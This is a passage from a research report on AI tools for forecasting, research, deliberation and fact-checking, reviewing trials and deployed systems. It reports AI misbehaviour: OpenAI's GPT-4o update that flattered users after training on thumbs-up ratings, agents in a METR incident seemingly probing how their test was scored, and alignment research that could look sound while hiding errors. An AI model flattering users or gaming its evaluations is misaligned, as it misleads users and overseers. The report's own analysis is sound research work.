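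The rules have to stop people from guessing lazily or agreeing on a number in advance. If the rules work, the best way to predict another group of careful forecasters' answers is to think carefully about the question oneself. Karger and colleagues report that people's reciprocal scores are closely related to their accuracy on short-range questions. They still treat the method as a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as it reduces noise and bias or predicts things that people can check.

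Unlike the other methods based on forecasting, reciprocal scoring can also cover questions that will never have an objective answer, such as which explanation of a risk is most insightful or which policy would reduce it most. But it can't correct an error that all the experts share. The best forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and under reciprocal scoring, anyone who expected faster progress would have lost points for predicting that the other team agreed. The method was also designed for people. An AI trained on it would learn to predict what a panel of experts will say. That is useful if the panel is good, but the training wouldn't reward the AI for doing better than the panel.

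Karger and colleagues suggest combining it with early-warning questions. For instance, to judge forecasts of whether AI will have disrupted office work by 2040, organisers could ask experts to name events in the next few years that would make this more likely, then score everyone's forecasts of those events. The scores would be based on actual outcomes, but their relevance to 2040 would depend on how well the experts had chosen the events.

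### Whether skill carries over to questions nobody can check

All this matters less if a model that learns from checkable questions also becomes good at the others, as Ngo suggested in his exchange with Christiano. The forecasting experiments give this some support. After training on news questions, OpenForecaster was also better calibrated on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. An AI adviser whose confidence matches its accuracy can answer "I don't know" instead of inventing something, which would be valuable on almost any subject.

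Other results are less promising. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on questions with open answers, it got no better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they had to train it on both kinds. If skill doesn't carry over from one form of forecasting question to another, it is risky to assume that it carries over to policy advice. Elasky and colleagues note that AI has succeeded in coding and mathematics but still lags in areas such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where computers can't easily check the result.

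Forethought expects most epistemic tools to become fairly useful without a solution to this problem, because general models already make sensible judgements on many subjects. It thinks the difficulty comes when developers try to make the tools very good and cannot tell whether a change is an improvement.

Researchers can partly test for carry-over with an approach called sandwiching. They choose questions that experts can answer but the model's supervisors can't, let the supervisors train or question the model, and then have the experts mark the results. A literature review on iron supplements would suit this well, since a specialist could identify its errors. No expert could mark an answer about the effects of a pension reform in 2060 in the same way, so for questions like that, developers would have to trust a method because it had worked on easier ones.

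## Trials of AI help with research, forecasting and policy

An AI research assistant or forecaster is useful only if people reach better conclusions with it than without it. Suppose an analyst answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, her AI assistant answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she trusts herself whenever they disagree, she stays at 60%. If she always defers to the assistant, she reaches 80% but adds nothing. If she could always tell which was right, she would reach 92%, because both are wrong on only 8% of the questions. If she always picked the wrong answer when they disagreed, she would fall to 48%. The assistant's own score is 80% in all four cases, so researchers have to test people and tools together.

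### Research with and without a ready-made score

In some experiments on AI research, agents do all the work and people only judge the result. Two such experiments from the summer of 2026 both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but got very different results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents problems that already had benchmarks. The project, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small model with it and receive a score. It then posted the result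 so the other four could build on it.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaved honestly in 40% of test cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each problem using a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 64% of the gap on one and 16% on the other would score 32%, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero.

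The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour but didn't eliminate them. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They didn't carry over when agents worked towards only one benchmark, so the result depended on people having already built several good tests for each problem.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. Chen and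 colleagues acknowledge both points. But they also started 30 new searches from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 searches in which the agents chose their own direction.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on questions from two unpublished papers. Neither question had a benchmark, and an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. The unpublished papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

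The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments without help, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the agents failed at deciding what to investigate and what the evidence showed. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, saw some promising results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called "a huge leap".

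Criticism from AI reviewers didn't help much. They raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

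The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. The standard was also higher than in the other experiment, since getting into a leading conference is harder than improving a small model's benchmark scores. The contrast still fits the argument about feedback. The agents could find good methods by trial and error when they got a score every half hour, but they were bad at judging for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

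Chen and colleagues give another reason to expect automation to speed up safety research less than capabilities research. Some alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so testing a fix would take far longer than half an hour.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. It argues that this could happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone, because many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise. A rejected paper does little damage by comparison, because everyone knows it failed.

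### Finding and checking evidence

Ought intended Elicit for reviewing literature, a more modest task than running a whole project. Researchers can test this kind of assistant against a thorough search by specialists, measuring its recall (the share of the relevant papers that it finds) and its precision (the share of the papers it returns that are relevant). If specialists know of 50 relevant papers and the assistant returns 40, of which 30 are relevant, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A user can spot the ten irrelevant papers by reading them, but she can't tell from the list that 20 relevant ones are missing. If those 20 are mostly trials in which a treatment didn't work, she may wrongly conclude that the treatment works.

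In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents were evidently better at finding relevant work than at using it. The original researchers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents' finished papers cited far fewer works than the originals, 36 against 69 in one case and 16 against 52 in the other. A shorter list isn't necessarily worse, but one reviewer also found that the agent had contributed little beyond already published methods.

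How an assistant presents its findings also affects whether people benefit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people judging factual accuracy. Most kinds didn't make people more accurate, but showing them the AI's search results and selected evidence did, because it best helped them rely on the AI to the right extent. The researchers also had the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and left the rest to people. This gave 89.3% accuracy when the people had no help and 91.3% when they saw the AI's evidence, which was better than the AI achieved alone.

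This supports Ought's preference for showing the steps behind an answer, at least when the user can check them quickly. The improvement is also easy to make, since a developer can show the evidence without training a new model.

### Whether research help also serves risky work

AI research assistants are dual-use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with risky work in biology. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted procedures that have both beneficial and dangerous uses. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet.

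On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, which is not a significant difference. So few people succeeded that the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. To have a good chance of detecting even a doubling, the researchers would have needed at least 250 people in each group instead of about 76. When they later combined all the tasks, they estimated that the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, but this result was also consistent with AI having no effect.

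AI helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that it raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Such tests may therefore overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory, where people also need practical skill.

This result is mildly reassuring about spillover from research assistants, but it doesn't show that they help defenders more than attackers. Developing a vaccine also takes practical skill, so the same obstacle could limit the benefits. The models in the trial are more than a year old.

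### People forecasting with an AI assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions about the end of December, such as how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on the 31st (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Everyone could consult a chatbot. One randomly chosen group had a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

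The table shows the average error in each group, where lower is better. The researchers scaled the errors to combine them across different questions.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model that gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good forecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both assistants improved people's forecasts, the good one by 24% and the biased one by 28%. Yet when the researchers asked the assistants for their own forecasts, the biased one was further from the truth on every question. For example, its forecast of the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea was 471% too high, while the good one's was 20% too high.

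The most likely explanation is that participants had little idea how large the answers should be. Few people know how many flights operate in a day, for example, and participants could type any number. The biased assistant's answer to that question was 46% too high, but it still gave a useful sense of scale. If this explanation is right, the trial shows that AI can prevent wild guesses, which is less impressive than improving the judgement of someone who already knows the subject.

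One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, accounts for much of the biased assistant's success. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and leaving the question out also removes a case in which the good assistant misled its users. Its estimate of the network's computing power was about half the true figure, and its users did slightly worse on that question than the control group.

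The trial can't show how people would have done without any AI. It also doesn't settle whether they would notice the subtle manipulation in Finnveden's proposed red-team test, because the biased assistant was only careless in a general way.

A newer and much smaller trial suggests that the effect of AI varies greatly between users. In Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, 78 people in teams of three forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, some with AI models and some without. Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% would score 25.

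| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own prices | – | 3.5 |

The people with AI averaged about 13.6 overall, only slightly better than the people without it and far worse than the models alone. Those who used AI to confirm a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. The nine people who reasoned with the AI did very well, but Ming overstates their result by saying they "matched or exceeded" the market. Their average was slightly worse than the market's.

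These results justify a larger trial but little more. Ming doesn't report assigning AI at random, and sorted people into types afterwards, so the way they used AI may not have caused the difference. The successful group also scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to see other people's points of view. Teammates worked together, so nine people may provide only a few independent results. The second group's score of 10.4 is also puzzling, because even the weakest model scored 7.1 alone, and people who simply copied its answers should have done better than 10.4.

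Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. The share who reasoned with the AI was somewhat higher, at 30% instead of 21%, but people who might otherwise have copied it scored 14.9, no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at only about 1 or 2 out of 10. If that result holds up, companies have little commercial reason to build assistants that make their users think harder.

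People who use the same AI tools may make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for this among Metaculus forecasters and found no evidence that they had picked up the errors typical of AI models since ChatGPT appeared. These forecasters are experienced and care about accuracy, though, so people who forecast less often may be easier to influence. The data can't show who had used AI, so the researchers recommend a randomised experiment. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested for shared mistakes by combining the forecasts within each group, and found no consistent evidence that AI assistance made the combined forecast worse.

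### From a better forecast to a better decision

Businesses can see what happens after they act on a forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) mentions a study of a bakery in which AI improved the accuracy of next-day sales forecasts and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

One possible reason is that the bakery followed the forecasts too closely and ran out of bread. If a loaf costs £1 to make and sells for £3, baking one too many loses £1, but baking one too few gives up £2 of profit, so the bakery should bake enough to meet demand on two days out of three. If it bakes only what it expects to sell on a typical day, it will run out about half the time. A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision when people use it without considering how bad each kind of mistake would be.

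The same paper describes a large retail field experiment that compared different degrees of human involvement in forecasting demand. AI alone did best when conditions were very uncertain and the forecast covered a short period. Adding people improved accuracy when conditions were stable and the forecast covered a longer period. This gives some hope that human judgement can help with long-range questions, although demand in a stable market is much easier to predict than the effects of a pension reform.

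Organisations may also ignore good forecasts. American intelligence agencies sponsored the tournament that made superforecasters famous, but Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that they didn't adopt the winning methods for their own decisions, even though these were much more accurate than the alternatives. Several large companies set up internal prediction markets, and most later dropped them, though many of the markets had improved accuracy. Paal blames the time these methods take and their limited relevance, since leaders often face broader questions than a tournament can score. AI could reduce the time considerably, but it helps less with relevance, because someone still has to connect a precise forecast to the decision.

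### Helping a group agree on a policy

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested AI as a mediator on policy questions. They built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

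Each member first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. Software combined the predicted rankings as in an election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to draft new statements. The round took about 15 minutes. Using rankings instead of ratings makes it harder for someone to gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

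In 75 of the groups, a trained participant acted as mediator and was promised a bonus for writing popular statements. The others preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were slightly longer, but people agreed with them more even after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. Group members' opinions also moved closer together after mediation, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions directly.

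The criticisms improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. To check whether people liked the revision only because they had put effort into it, the researchers gave another set of groups some revisions that the machine had written without seeing the criticisms. People ranked these lower than revisions that used the criticisms.

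A lead of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators weren't professionals. A larger problem is that the system is designed to produce statements that people endorse, and everyone in a group can endorse a statement that rests on a mistaken belief about what a policy would cost. Endorsement gives quick feedback, but it is only a proxy for a good decision. Training a model to predict which statement people will endorse is also close to training one to predict which message will persuade them.

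Several critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for it may undermine the free discussion he valued. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule each reflects a particular view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also warn that technical solutions can take the politics out of political questions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) credits the procedure with making people consider different perspectives, but notes that participants never interact directly.

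The machine's weighting of minority views supports the point about hidden choices. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that its first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revisions gave minority views extra weight. Some people would call this a fault and others a safeguard against majority rule. The developers can change the balance by choosing a different voting rule, so whoever runs the system has some power over the result.

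The 2026 paper also gives an example of the kind of decision such a tool might speed up. American patients, doctors and officials took 20 years to agree on new rules for allocating donated kidneys, weighing medical urgency, waiting time and expected years of life. People's lives depended on the result. The groups in the experiment had an hour for three questions, and nothing depended on what they agreed.

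### How close the trials came to real decisions

The six main trials differ in what they measured and in what they can show about AI assistance.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | Comparison | Closeness to a real decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Improvement on safety benchmarks | Untrained models, and ideas from 28 researchers | Fairly close for AI developers, but mostly on small models |
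| Kirgis and colleagues | Experts' reviews of finished papers | The usual standard of a leading conference | Close; the reviewers had worked on the same questions |
| Hong and colleagues | Success at laboratory procedures | People with the internet but no AI | Close; practical work over eight weeks |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Errors in numerical forecasts | People with a weaker chatbot | Distant; only a prize depended on the forecasts |
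| Ming | Brier scores | People without AI, AI alone and a market | Distant; nobody acted on the forecasts |
| Tessler and colleagues | Preferred statements and changes in opinion | Human mediators and direct exchange of opinions | Real policy questions, but no decision followed |

The trials by Hong's and Schoenegger's teams give the clearest evidence of uplift, because they randomly assigned the kind of help each person received. Only Ming compared people using AI with both people alone and AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether the combination is worth having. The experiments by Chen's and Kirgis's teams measured what agents can do on their own, so they give little evidence of how much a researcher would gain from working with one.

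None of the six involved an official making a policy decision. A ministry could run a closer test without waiting decades for results. It could ask officials to predict what forthcoming evaluations of real programmes will find, such as whether a training scheme raises employment, and randomly choose which officials get an AI assistant. The evaluations would supply answers about cause and effect, which ordinary forecasting contests rarely do. The ministry could then ask the officials which programmes they would fund, to see whether better predictions changed their choices.

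## What happens when these systems are in everyday use

Trials end after a few weeks, but companies keep adjusting a released product to suit its users. Unlike trials, everyday use therefore gives evidence about which behaviour companies end up rewarding and which tools people and institutions keep using.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened even though OpenAI tests its models extensively.

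In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model answer many prompts and scores each answer with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It gives each signal a weight and trains the model on the combined score. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the new signal probably added to the flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

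A small change in the weights can be enough to make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. In an invented example, the candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and the rest on user approval, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. Reducing the main signal's weight to 60% puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

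OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who still had the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had no figure to set against the good results. It released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

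OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to people's long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for flattery and block a release over this kind of fault even if users liked the model.

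OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report testing the changes by removing them one at a time. But the episode closely fits the argument about proxies, since an assistant that many people use for advice became a worse adviser when quick thumbs-up ratings gained influence. The fast withdrawal is only partly reassuring, because users can notice gross flattery over a weekend. If the update had instead made pension advice slightly too optimistic, users might have kept rating it well for years.

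AI agents with no user to please can also focus on a score. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident from the previous month and found that the agents involved seemed to be acting mainly to find out how their test was scored.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have been optimising for clicks and replies for much longer than AI companies have been training on thumbs-up ratings. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured posts that were angry or attacked the other political side. People slightly preferred its selection overall but not its selection of political posts, which suggests that engagement was a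 poor proxy for what they wanted to read about politics.

It is harder to show that feeds change what people think. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. Critics later pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the algorithmic feed used for comparison wasn't quite the usual one.

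Experiments that turn off an algorithmic feed may also miss effects that persist afterwards. In 2023 Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, but people who switched away from it didn't move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch had a significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party or which party they supported.

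In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move only hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,200 X users during the 2024 election campaign. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had changed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

These effects are small and don't support the claim that feeds have ruined people's judgement. But the experiments may miss some of the harm, because they only changed the feeds of scattered individuals. If politicians write angrier posts because engagement ranking spreads those posts further, people with a chronological feed will see them too. The clearest result is that ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform for longer, which gives companies a strong reason to keep using it even if it does nothing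 for users' understanding.

### Community Notes written by AI

X also runs one of the most widely used epistemic tools, Community Notes. Volunteers propose short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

The software estimates this by fitting a formula to all the ratings. In simplified form, the rating that user *u* is expected to give note *n* is

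$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generously the user tends to rate, *f<sub>u</sub>* is the user's viewpoint and *f<sub>n</sub>* is the note's slant. In practice the viewpoint closely matches political ideology, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right. The note's helpfulness score is *i<sub>n</sub>*, and X displays the note if this score is high enough.

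Suppose 800 left-leaning people (*f<sub>u</sub>* = −1) and 200 right-leaning people (*f<sub>u</sub>* = 1) rate two notes, and the average rating across all notes is 0.5. On the left, 90% rate the first note helpful, compared with 10% on the right. The second note is rated helpful by 70% of each group. In a simple vote, the first note would win by 74% to 70%. But the formula attributes the first note's differences from the average rating entirely to its slant (*f<sub>n</sub>* = −0.4), so its helpfulness score is 0. The second note has no slant and scores 0.2.

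Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have been able to use AI to propose Community Notes on X, while people still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest AI writer, which their team built at X's owner. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. On posts where it and someone else both proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time, which matters because a note can't help people who have already read the post and moved on.

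The number of displayed notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. X's team says AI helped cause this increase, but there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many notes people would have written without it. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written proposals. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that volunteers saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. If so, some of those notes replaced human ones.

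In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The shares of AI and human notes that would have been displayed were too similar to tell which did better.

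Raters thought the AI's notes had better sources and less biased language. But they also called the notes unnecessary more often (37% against 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI's advantage was large on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

Community Notes is relevant to which AI tools should be built first because it provides a quick training signal for an epistemic tool. X's team trains its AI note writer on which notes volunteers found helpful, and thousands of new ratings arrive every day. Approval from people who usually disagree is harder to win with flattery than approval from one user, but it is still a proxy for accuracy. Raters could approve a false claim that both sides believe, or fail to approve a true one that one side rejects.

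The display rule also has a gap, because X never displays a note that says a post is accurate. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that volunteers had still written 2,981 such notes on posts that people had asked X's chatbot Grok to check. Hidden notes can also do damage. Columbia Journalism Review describes how an incorrect draft that X's system had never approved spread as a screenshot and became the basis for a post by Senator Ted Cruz, which has since been deleted.

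### Asking a chatbot for information

The largest study of how people use chatbots, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), suggests strong demand for epistemic tools. It used software to classify a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, and about 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a program. By subject, practical guidance accounted for nearly 30% of use and seeking information for about a quarter. OpenAI staff took part in the research, and the sample left out business accounts. The figures also don't show whether people got what they wanted.

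On X, people often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* found about 1.7 million such requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, in eight months of 2025. In a sample from early 2026, Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of the posts people asked about displayed a Community Note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts true. If those verdicts were right, people questioned accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

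It is hard to establish whether Grok was right. In a later version of the 2025 study, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. An earlier version, with 100 posts, found a larger gap, 54.5% against 64.0%. Many of the posts were evidently hard to check even for professionals, so a disagreement between Grok and a fact-checker doesn't always mean that Grok was wrong.

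Tests with agreed answers give error rates, but these depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four assistants about the news and had journalists mark the answers. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had poor sourcing, but only 20% had a major problem with accuracy. The EBU and BBC also found that the share with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% on a like-for-like comparison with the BBC's earlier study.

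In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI reported errors in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so its figures need independent checking. It also found that the answers that looked most professional and seemed to have the strongest citations were the most likely to contain hidden mistakes. If that is right, users who judge answers by their presentation will trust the ones most likely to mislead them.

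*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is more favourable. The charity asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about the study's more sensitive civic subjects. But the chatbots sometimes gave out-of-date figures or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. They did worse on false claims circulating online at the time. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation even after the charity had published corrections.

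We can't tell from these error rates whether chatbots leave people better informed, because that depends on what people would have done otherwise. A chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time helps someone whose own searches would have misled her 30% of the time, but harms someone who would have asked a reliable specialist. Comparing chatbot users with non-users wouldn't answer the question either, since the two groups may have differed in knowledge and interests from the start.

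NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Every chatbot spotted the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

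Measuring how these systems affect people takes random assignment. *@Grok Is This True?* describes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. People's responses depended on their politics when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. AI companies already use A/B tests to learn which model people like, so they could run similar experiments on real users. They would only need to ask some users a few factual questions afterwards.

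### Reading the public's replies to government

When a UK ministry asks the public about a proposal, the government's tool Consult identifies the main themes in the replies and sorts each reply under them. Officials used to do this by hand. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that the government spends £20 million a year on analysing about 500 consultations, and says initial tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper.

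The published evaluations use the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of Consult's themes that reviewers thought correct) and recall (*R*, the share of the correct themes that it found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Consult, an AI tool that sorts consultation replies by theme, was first used live on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It had an F1 score of 0.76 (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of replies. The UK government later evaluated it on a consultation about disability benefits, where 125 people reviewed 87,738 replies. Its F1 score was 0.816, and reviewers left 73% of its sorting unchanged. Two reviewers gave the same reply identical themes only 65% of the time.

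Consult therefore seems to sort replies about as consistently as people do. But reviewers who start with the tool's answer may accept it because changing it takes effort, which would exaggerate the agreement. The Scottish evaluation also found that Consult's mistakes made almost no difference to the ranking of themes by popularity. That is reassuring for a minister who wants to know what most people think. But if forty lawyers among forty thousand respondents spotted a fault in the proposal, a tool could miss all forty replies without changing the ranking. DSIT, the ministry responsible for Consult, says officials will always review the themes and how replies are sorted. None of these evaluations tested whether the tool improved a decision.

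### Accurate forecasts that policymakers ignored

Consult fits into a job that officials already have to do, but the forecasting methods that American intelligence agencies funded were harder to bring into everyday use.

Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, report that Tetlock's team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The agencies also ran a prediction market for their own staff for about a decade. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found its forecasts more accurate than those in intelligence reports on the same questions. David Mandel, a psychologist who studies intelligence analysis, replied that it was too early to tell whether the market was more accurate. The reports seldom gave probabilities, so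 readers had to guess what probabilities the writers meant, and some of the errors attributed to the reports may have come from those guesses.

Even so, policymakers made little use of either. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023) studied the prediction market in *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis* and put much of the blame on bureaucracy. Another reason is probably the one Paal gives, that tournament questions are too narrow for the decisions leaders face. A probability without an explanation also gives an official little to tell a minister who asks why, and an official who relies on 70% forecasts will look foolish about three times in ten even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

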